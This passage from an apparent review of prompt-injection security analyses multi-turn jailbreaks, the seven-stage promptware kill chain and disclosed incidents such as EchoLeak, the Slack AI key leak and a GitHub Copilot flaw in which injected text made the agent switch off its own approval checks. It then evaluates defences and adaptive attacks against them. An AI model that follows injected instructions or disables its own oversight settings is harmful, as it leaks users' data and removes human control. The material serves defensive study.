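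*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares conversations with single prompts that a program generated for the same kinds of harmful goal. It reports that prompts that seem benign on their own can become effective jailbreaks over several turns. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, though. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method also involves decisions about when to retry, change direction and stop. A higher success rate may therefore come from better prompts, better decisions or a larger search budget.

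Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a conversation an attack still needs once someone has found it. They took attacks that automated programs had produced, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The model under attack wrote new answers. If vⱼ is the attack's original score at turn j, and ṽⱼ,ₖ is the score after replaying only the last k messages, the "effective horizon" is the smallest k that does about as well:

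H = min{k : ṽⱼ,ₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε}

Here ε is the small drop in score that the researchers allowed. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the full length, meaning that about half of the messages were enough on average. The averages for two-turn attacks imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one program and 64% for the other.

This is evidence against the idea that a model always has to be worn down step by step. Much of the value of the early messages seems to come from helping the attacker find a later message that works, and the researchers caution that current methods may still need them for that. The figure of one half may also be somewhat low, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A short replay can occasionally succeed by luck, and the method keeps the shortest one that succeeds.

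An attacker can also invent earlier conversation by including in a single message a transcript in which the assistant has already agreed to similar requests, sometimes many times. This is a form of imitated formatting. The model may fail to tell real turns from invented ones, but the application keeps its own record of the conversation and can check which replies the model wrote. That check doesn't help against a gradual attack, because the model did write the earlier replies.

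### From injected text to an outside effect

In an agent, the steps of an attack path are mostly actions. Suppose the recruiter's assistant can open web pages, read the recruiter's calendar, send invitations and save notes for later. If the designer's hidden text asked for an interview, the assistant would use the calendar tool to find the recruiter's free times, then send the designer an invitation. Each action is a normal part of its job, and each result provides what the next step needs.

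The text can have effects after the task ends. If the assistant saves a note that the designer is a preferred candidate, that note may enter every later conversation about hiring, even if the designer has since deleted the web page. An injected instruction can also depend on a later trigger, for example by asking the assistant to add a flan recipe the next time the user says thank you. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes such delayed instructions as a way to attack agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted data. The instruction doesn't affect the current plan, but it is still in the context when the agent makes the next one.

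### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

A kill chain models a cyberattack as a series of stages. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to what they call promptware, meaning text, images or sound that make an application's model behave like malware. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of seven stages each one included. The last column below adds up their entries.

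| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a restriction | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out which tools and data are in reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available after the first session | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
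| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | 36 |

Initial access covers placing the injected text and any evasion needed to get it past an input filter. It ends once the text is in the context, whether or not the model obeys. Brodt and colleagues equate the second stage, privilege escalation, with jailbreaking, and define it broadly enough to include breaking an application's own rules.

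Promptware does its reconnaissance after breaking in, when it can have the model examine its surroundings, whereas a conventional intruder studies the target first. This could help an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which assistant will read it. Reconnaissance appears in only one case, probably because most of the attackers were researchers who had chosen a product and planned the steps in advance.

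Injected text persists weakly when it sits in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect only when the application retrieves it. It persists more strongly when it reaches the assistant's long-term memory and enters every later conversation. Command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a public GitHub page for new orders, so the attacker could change the goal without another injection.

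Lateral movement can happen on one device or between several. In 2024, researchers demonstrated movement between devices with a worm called Morris II. It made email assistants copy the injected text into outgoing messages, where other assistants could read it, so one injection can reach many victims. The final stage, actions on objective, ranges from a manipulated answer to data theft, payments and control of devices in the victim's home.

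An attack path doesn't need all seven stages, and attackers can merge or reorder them. By the paper's count, none of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but 7 of 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case had more than five.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that prompt injection has evolved into a way of delivering malware. The trend toward attacks with more stages is believable, but its size depends on what counts as a stage. Their definition of persistence includes an unread email in a mailbox. If only the stronger form of persistence and similar lasting changes counted, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17, though the increase over time would remain. The cases are also prominent examples, not a random sample, and later products had more tools and memory for researchers to attack.

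### What the comparison with malware explains

The comparison is most useful for thinking about what happens after the injected text enters the system. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application with no memory, no connection to other systems and no powerful tools carries less risk than one that has them, even if both are equally likely to follow an injected instruction. The comparison also becomes literal when an agent runs code for the attacker. In several of the 36 cases, injected text only provided initial access, and ordinary malware carried out the later steps.

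It is least reliable at the second stage. In conventional security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the intruder didn't have. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that people who write about language models use the phrase both for getting a model past its refusals or instructions and for steering an agent to misuse access it already has, as in the confused deputy problem. The second may not require getting past any refusal.

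Brodt and colleagues write that initial access may be enough when the model would perform the requested action anyway, yet their table lists privilege escalation in 33 of the 36 cases. The entry for EchoLeak mentions only that Microsoft's assistant automatically mixes retrieved material, which is hardly a jailbreak. McHugh classifies EchoLeak mainly as misuse of existing access. A defender who takes "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking might train the model to refuse more harmful requests, which does little when every action is one the assistant is supposed to perform.

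Malware is also more predictable than injected text. Brodt and colleagues note that an operating system runs a given command the same way each time, while a language model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. Malware scanners can search for known pieces of code, but many different sentences can lead an agent to the same action. McHugh therefore recommends that analysts label an attack by the tool or effect it targets rather than by its wording.

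McHugh's own model has seven components. Five describe the attack text and its cover, and the other two, the route in and the route out, describe the environment. This again groups the routes for data with placement.

### Three incidents that vendors have fixed

Public disclosures describe several complete attack paths through real products. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. PromptArmor disclosed a data leak in Slack's AI assistant. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's post *GitHub Copilot*, on Embrace The Red, covers CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant.

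| | EchoLeak | Slack AI | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Take private company data | Take a secret key from a private channel | Run code on a developer's computer |
| Placement | An email from outside the company | A public channel with one member | Source code, a web page or other text the agent reads |
| Framing | Routine steps for a human reader, with a compliance pretext | An imitated error message | None, only a plain instruction |
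| Evasion or add-on | Wording that a classifier missed; an image that carried data out | A link that carried data out | Invisible characters, in one variant |
| Permission that made the harm possible | Reading outside email together with internal data | Reading public and private channels together | Changing its own settings without approval |
| Fix | Microsoft's patch, completed in May 2025 | Slack's patch of 20 August 2024 | Microsoft's patch of August 2025 |

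EchoLeak did not require the user to click on anything or even open the attacker's email. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant material from the user's mailbox, files and chats, so an ordinary question about work could bring the email into the context. The email covered many workplace topics to make this more likely. The attack got past four safeguards: the injection classifier, the removal of outside links, the browser's list of approved image sources, and the citation that should have pointed the user to the email.

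Ravia calls the main fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything.

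The finders' two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page about the flaw, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. If that setting was available at the time, turning it on would have stopped the attack at the first step, whatever the email's wording.

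The Slack attack relied on a search feature that worked as Slack intended. Slack's assistant searched the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user had never joined. When a user asked for a key stored in a private channel, the assistant could retrieve both the key and the attacker's message. The attacker couldn't read the private channel and didn't need to know its contents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the assistant's answer cited only the private channel, so nothing in the answer pointed to the attacker's message.

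Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It deployed a patch the next day, when the disclosure became public. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and the victim had to ask a suitable question and then click the link. The attack therefore had more preconditions than EchoLeak, but every employee has a workspace account, so the flaw weakened the protection private channels are supposed to give against colleagues.

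The attack on GitHub Copilot relied on the agent's ability to write files in a project without asking. One of those files controlled whether the agent needed approval for other actions, so a single injected change could remove the check on every later step, including running commands. Rehberger's variant with invisible characters was less reliable than the visible one. Models often refused it, and the editor usually exposed it by displaying a warning about the characters.

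Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least two other researchers found it independently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, lists no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact as "total". The first patch may have been incomplete. In a November 2025 post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, the writer claims to have bypassed the fix and says Microsoft had released another. Rehberger had already warned that the agent could write to other sensitive configuration files, and argued that a person should approve any file change first.

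Brodt and colleagues assign four stages to each of these incidents, but the incidents differ in persistence. The EchoLeak email and the Slack message took effect only when someone asked a suitable question, while the changed Copilot setting stayed in force until someone changed it back.

### Thirteen incidents in PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis mapped these three incidents and ten others, all disclosed between 2024 and 2026, to their six classes. Not counting documented variants, four incidents used one class, six used two and three used the maximum of three.

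| Class | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 |
| Structural spoofing (imitated formatting) | 5 |
| Social engineering | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 2 |
| Output coercion (constraints on the answer) | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 |

Attackers were often more inventive in placing and hiding the text than in wording it. An attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. In another case, opening a coding workspace from a GitHub issue automatically passed the issue's hidden text to the agent. An attack on Claude began with a link that pre-filled the user's message, including text that the chat box didn't display. One demonstration against ChatGPT's Atlas browser worked with visible text on a page.

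The set leans toward systems with tools, as Damianakis and Psounis warn, and most of the cases were researchers' demonstrations. Someone proving that a flaw exists can stop at the first text that works, without adding any disguise the product doesn't require. Attackers in the LLMail-Inject competition faced several defences and combined more classes. Simple wording in public incidents may therefore mean only that the products had few defences against it.

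### The arithmetic of a path

If every step of a path must succeed, and the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Three steps at 50% give:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Repetition has the opposite effect. With fifty independent tries at 2%, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Both calculations can be badly wrong for real systems. The first makes long paths look safe, and the second makes even a low success rate look dangerous.

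Steps are rarely independent, because the outcome of one changes the chances of the next. The probability that three steps all succeed is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the vertical bar means "given that". A model that has mistaken an injected sentence for the user's instruction will probably make the same mistake with the next one. If the first step succeeds 50% of the time, and each later step succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole path succeeds 40.5% of the time. In the GitHub Copilot attack, the first step switched off the approval that the later steps would otherwise have needed.

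If three steps of an attack each succeed half the time overall, all three can succeed together anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, depending on how they are related. The rate is lowest when success at one step prevents success at another, as when a disguise gets past the filter but makes the text unreadable to the model. The chances of getting past each defence are most likely to multiply when the defences fail for different reasons. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same email, whereas a rule that blocks outside addresses doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

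A published attack path is also the result of deliberate search, not chance. The EchoLeak researchers looked for a weakness in each safeguard and changed their approach when they were blocked. For example, they replaced a link with an image so that the user no longer had to click. Multiplying the four safeguards' failure rates on ordinary attacks would have greatly underestimated the chance that such a search would succeed.

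Attempts often share the same model, filter and text, so their outcomes are not independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that each attempt has a 2% chance against every system, in which case at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 64% of the time. It could also mean that 2% of systems are vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none, in which case fifty attempts against a random system would succeed only 2% of the time. If each attempt had a 4% chance against half the systems and no chance against the other half, the figure would be about 43%.

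Wei, Lee and Erichson gave automated attackers five turns to get an answer to each of 159 harmful requests, and then five more for the requests that had failed. With an attack program called X-Teaming, the extra turns raised the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 46.5% to 54.7%. As a rough comparison, two independent tries at 46.5% would have given 71.4%. Success rates were lower than independent tries would have given for all six models tested, as one would expect if the easy requests succeed first and the hard ones remain.

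With a second program, ActorBreaker, the results for five of the six models came within three percentage points of the figure expected if the tries were independent. That closeness doesn't show that they were independent, because the second five turns continued the first conversation. The attacker may have learned enough from the first five turns to make up for the remaining requests being harder.

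Defenders can also benefit from repeated attempts. An attacker who sees how a system responds can improve each attempt, but the operator can notice the attempts and block the account or change the filter. One fix to a widely used product can end an attack on every customer. Attackers who plant text on a web page often don't find out why an attempt failed, so they learn less from each one than someone typing directly to the model.

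In November 2024, someone stole about $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, by persuading it to transfer the money. Brodt and colleagues' source records this as attempt number 482. If each attempt had had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of 481 failures in a row would have been about 0.006%. Most of the attempts probably had almost no chance, and the one that worked may have been very likely to work again, so a simple average success rate can be very misleading.

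## Defences against each part, and attackers who adapt

Most published defences target one part of an attack and have to recognise something about it, such as an imitated format, a disguise or a departure from the user's task. These defences have done badly when attackers could study them first. Other defences restrict what the system can do even after an attack has fooled the model, so they don't depend on recognising anything. They work better against such attackers, but they also prevent some useful work.

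### Ranking and marking the sources

Framing often succeeds because the model gives untrusted text too much authority. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to rank its sources by authority, or do both.

One way to train the ranking is to use pairs of answers. SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, start from an input x whose data contains an injected instruction. The good answer, y⁺, does what the user asked, and the bad answer, y⁻, does what the injection asked. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

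loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β sets how strongly a difference counts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as good answers become more likely relative to bad ones. The model could lower the loss by learning to ignore instructions in data, which is the aim, or by learning to recognise the injections in the training set.

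Meta SecAlign may have learned a good deal of the latter. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier test sets succeed against it. But when Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, replayed attacks that people had written against other models in a public competition, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign.

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks the untrusted text instead. In the competition's version, the application put random delimiters around the emails, replaced the spaces in them with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. An attacker who can't predict the random strings can't convincingly fake the end of an email. But the method still relies on the model to follow the rule, and the marks make the text harder to read.

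Spotlighting can look more effective than it is. With spotlighting on and several emails in the context, almost no attack worked against Phi-3, a small open model. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the complex formatting properly. If so, the attacks may have failed because the model couldn't read the emails, which would also make it useless as an email assistant. GPT-4o-mini stayed useful with spotlighting, and about half of the teams that tried to steal data from it succeeded.

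### Inspecting the text, the answer and the action

Decoding and normalising text before inspecting it can expose a disguise, but it doesn't help against an attack written in plain words. Many of the competition's successful attacks read like ordinary work emails. Two versions of Microsoft's text classifier, Prompt Shield, detected only 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its email tool.

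Output checks against add-ons, such as format checks and blocks on outside links, protect only the outputs they cover.

Checks on intent look for a change in the task. TaskTracker does this inside the model. It records the model's activations before and after the model reads outside data, then applies a simple classifier to the difference:

Δ = a(after) − a(before)

p = σ(w · Δ + b)

The weights w and b come from training, and p is the estimated probability that the data has changed the task. Reading a harmless email should add information without changing the model's task. The version of TaskTracker built on Phi-3 detected 76% of the same first-phase attacks, and versions built on newer models detected 88% and 95%.

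MELON runs the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data and not from the user. The method is appealing because it needs no examples of attacks. But it would presumably also flag instructions that the user wanted the agent to follow, such as those in a README file, and it assumes that injected text has the same effect in both runs.

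### What adaptive testing did to published defences

An adaptive attacker changes the attack according to how a defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers, using automated search and a competition with over 500 participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives the results for eight defences against prompt injection.

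| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
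| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The difference between adaptive and fixed attacks is sharpest where both were tested on AgentDojo. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Developers who saw only these figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

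Data Sentinel did no better, although its developers designed it to withstand adaptive attackers. It is a trained version of the detector that asks a model to repeat a secret code and ignore the suspect data. Its developers trained it against a simulated attacker that tries to evade it. Nasr and colleagues evaded Data Sentinel in every case they tried, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

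These results don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated search against the classifiers could see each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which are the most common kind, judging by the web searches.

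Other adaptive tests support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one in which attacks got past all eight defences tested, and another in which they evaded detectors based on activations, the approach TaskTracker uses. The benchmark lets attackers refine a deceptive web page for up to 10 rounds against each defence. It describes earlier adaptive testing of web agents as limited in scope, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of good scores for web agent defences.

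People are still better attackers than programs in at least some settings. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can show at most that a determined attempt to break the defence failed.

### Attackers facing a live defence

The LLMail-Inject competition better shows how much effort an attack takes. Its 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send an email of its own. They knew how the defences worked and learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies. They made 461,640 submissions over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

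In the main phase, about 180,000 of the 371,000 submissions reached the model undetected. Only 7,200 of those made the model call the email tool, and about 3,000 (0.8% of all submissions) did so with the right address and content.

Getting past the detectors seems to have made the attacks weaker. Emails that the detectors caught triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that got through. An attacker who rewrites an instruction to look innocent may also make the model less likely to follow it.

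The table compares the defences. The first column of figures covers teams that tried to steal data from GPT-4o-mini. The second averages over all four scenarios, counting only teams that eventually succeeded. The third comes from a later replay of first-phase emails that had triggered the tool.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before success | Working attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
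| Prompt Shield, a text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| A language model acting as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8%, detectors only |

A detection rate measured on attacks written for other defences is a poor guide to how well a detector will hold up against people trying to beat it. The judge detected 99.4% of the working attacks among the replayed emails, but people had written many of those emails to beat some other defence. The teams in the first column were working on the judge itself, and about a third of them beat it.

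Results also varied widely around the averages in the second column. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948, nearly twice the average, so some teams needed only a few submissions and others thousands.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody then beat GPT-4o-mini with all of them switched on. That is encouraging, but the organisers changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the models behind TaskTracker and several other things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. The second phase was also shorter and had about a quarter as many submissions.

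Abdelnabi and colleagues found that stacking defences helped most, whereas Nasr and colleagues report that adding more detectors doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Both can be right, because a few hundred teams with limited feedback may fail where a well-funded search would succeed. An operator who mainly faces opportunists can reasonably value the delay that stacked defences cause, particularly if hundreds of failed attempts would draw attention. But the operator shouldn't rely on that delay to protect something worth a larger effort to an attacker.

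### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Developers often test defences on ready-made benchmarks, which contain a narrow selection of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis checked which of PIAtlas's six classes appear in at least 5% of each benchmark's templates. Among the common agent benchmarks, ASB and InjecAgent use two classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn use four. None of these benchmarks includes a role or a fictional setting.

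The count of four for AgentDojo and AgentDyn is generous, because it depends on treating four of their 47 templates as obfuscation when those templates only write a tool's arguments as data. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo without being tested against a cipher, a translated instruction or a role-play.

The attacks in LLMail-Inject have a very different mix. The next table compares 4,663 templates from thirteen ready-made sets with a random sample of 4,000 from the competition's first phase.

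| Class | Ready-made sets | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Imitated structure | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Roles and other scenarios | 14% | 4% |
| Constraints on the answer | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks underrepresent. They recommend that every benchmark cover all six classes and include attacks from adaptive opponents. The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison supports it less strongly than the size of the differences suggests.

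The competition had no comparison group attacking an undefended assistant, so the mix could reflect the task as well as the defences. Everyone had the same main goal of making an email assistant send a message. The conversation markers for Phi-3, one of the two target models, were easy to imitate because they are public. The leading teams often imitated them, and the organisers began stripping such markers in the second phase. The sample also pools all the first phase's scenarios and defences, so we can't tell from it which defence prompted which kind of attack.

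Repetition could also skew the 69% figure. Teams adjusted and resubmitted their emails, so the competition's templates include many near-duplicates, and a team that submitted many emails with the same disguise could raise the share of obfuscation considerably. The figure also measures only how often people tried obfuscation, not how often it worked.

The success rate of about 2% is for distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues' 0.8% counts repeated submissions and covers only the first phase of LLMail-Inject.

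Better coverage would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% in AgentDojo's own setting by changing the attacks, without a new set of tasks.

### Separating control from data

A system can avoid much of this contest if untrusted text has no way to choose its actions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt. Suppose the recruiter asks an assistant to find the email address on the designer's page and send an invitation for the first free slot next week. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

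1. A planning model reads the recruiter's request, but never the page, and writes a short program: open the page, extract the address, find a free slot, send the invitation.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those origins against a security policy.

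The program P depends only on the user's request u and the list of tools T, so the data d can't add a step to it:

P = f(u, T)

The software also tracks values as the program combines them. If it computes a new value from a and b, the new value inherits the origins of both:

origins(g(a, b)) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)

A policy might allow the assistant to send the recruiter's notes only to addresses the recruiter supplied. If the designer's page contained a different address, the software would block any message to it or ask the recruiter. This protection is much closer to a parameterised database query than anything training provides, because it holds even if the second model treats all of the injected text as genuine.

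The guarantee covers only which actions the system takes and where data goes. Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest guarantees of this kind don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data. The second model can still return the wrong address, write a misleading summary or give the designer a perfect score, and the program will use the result. The protection also depends on the policies, since a rule that lets any address receive the notes does not protect them.

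The design works well when someone can write the plan in advance, but a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for" gives the planner almost no information to plan from, because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short and well defined, and it could be larger in messier work. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies.

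### Limiting what an agent can combine

A simpler approach is to separate abilities that are dangerous together. An agent that has read untrusted text might lose access to private files, or the ability to send data out, until it restarts with a clean context. Willison's "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally) is the usual guide to which combinations to avoid.

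Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected several such arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). In one that fits the recruiter's problem well, the application gives each portfolio to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may return only a number. Ordinary code then sorts the candidates by score. The designer's hidden sentence can still raise the designer's own score, but it can't lower anyone else's, and it can't make the model read the recruiter's calendar or send an email.

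The drawback is that no model compares two portfolios side by side, as a person would probably do to choose between close candidates. Another pattern lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This prevents an injected web page from influencing the model, but also prevents the model from using information from web pages.

Information-flow control makes the same idea more flexible by attaching labels to data. Once an agent reads something with an untrusted label, everything it writes afterwards carries that label, and the software blocks tools that require trusted input. Because labels spread this way, reading one newsletter in the inbox could block the calendar tool for the rest of the session. Operators then have to clear labels by hand or write exceptions, and attackers can look for ways to exploit each exception.

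Like CaMeL's, the strength of these limits doesn't depend on how clever the attack text is, so even a skilled attacker gains little from rewriting it. The attacker has to find a mistake in the rules instead, as researchers did with the lists of approved web addresses. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a design of this kind, so their results aren't evidence for or against such designs.

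### Asking a person

Human confirmation is the last safeguard before an action takes effect. It can be a fixed rule in the software, as in Google Workspace, or an instruction to the model, which an injection may override.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for the second kind. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. It then repeated the test with a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

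| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with payments, but helped the newer one only a little. It made no real difference to Astra's data leaks. A model may not realise that it is about to leak something, and then a rule about asking first won't help. OpenAI designed these tests to catch a model's own mistakes, so an attacker who tries to stop the model from asking could cause more failures than they found.

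Confirmation enforced by software avoids that problem but depends on the person's attention. Someone who approves forty requests a day will probably approve a malicious one too. The request also has to show what will happen, such as the actual recipient and file, because a description written by a fooled model could be as misleading as the injection. Even a careful recruiter would approve an invitation to a highly rated designer, because the invitation looks normal.

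Requiring approval for every action would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. A reasonable compromise is to require it only for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, though attackers can still exploit the actions that don't need approval.

### How well current models resist

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection, at least on the tests their makers report. The results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts, so the table gives both.

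| Model and date | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
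| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection of attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection of attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The Claude figures come from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card. They describe an old model by now, but they show why a single number for "resistance" is nearly meaningless, since attacks on the same model never succeeded in one setting and usually succeeded in another. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others.

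The OpenAI rows allow a fairer comparison, since each test covers both models. On OpenAI's own test, success per attempt fell by a factor of 18. On the test from Gray Swan, an outside company, success within 15 attempts fell by a factor of three. There was less room to improve on direct attacks, where TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of about 0.05% for Sol and OpenAI reports 0.01% for Astra.

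OpenAI's internal test probably overstates Astra's resistance to attack. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra has been trained against similar attacks. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from competitions earlier in 2026, so they better test whether that training carries over to other attacks. But they were a fixed set that nobody adjusted to Astra's responses, so 8.5% doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve in 15 attempts against Astra itself.

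There is still good reason to think some of the improvement is real. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed repeatedly, while training against an attacker that kept adapting made models robust to the kinds of attack that attacker used. GPT-Red applies the second approach to language models, whereas the older defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly relied on examples prepared in advance.

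Human-written attacks have already shown one case in which progress on benchmarks was misleading. At most 0.2% of attacks on the usual agent benchmarks succeeded against GPT-5, but 22.8% of attacks replayed from the LLMail-Inject competition did, even with the model's reasoning set to high. Later models did better on a related test, for which Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write 500 new attacks based on the competition's successful techniques, with no refinement after failures. These attacks succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Model size may matter as much as age here, since GPT-5.4-mini is the newer of the two.

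Damianakis and Psounis report preliminary results against GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the same generation as Astra. They gave their program the user's task and the attacker's goal, and it repeatedly refined AgentDojo's injections. Its success rate per attempt was within the range OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's targets, but it broke a high share of tasks at least once. They don't give exact figures yet. If the finding holds, these models resist most single attempts but remain vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

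Anthropic's models show a similar trend, though fewer details are public. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the next versions resisted indirect injection even better, but Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. This matters for framing because a false claim of approval is one of the easiest things to add to an email.

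Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and uses the results to retrain its defences. Gavish, writing for Google, reports that training Gemini on new attack patterns lowered the attack success rate without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates.

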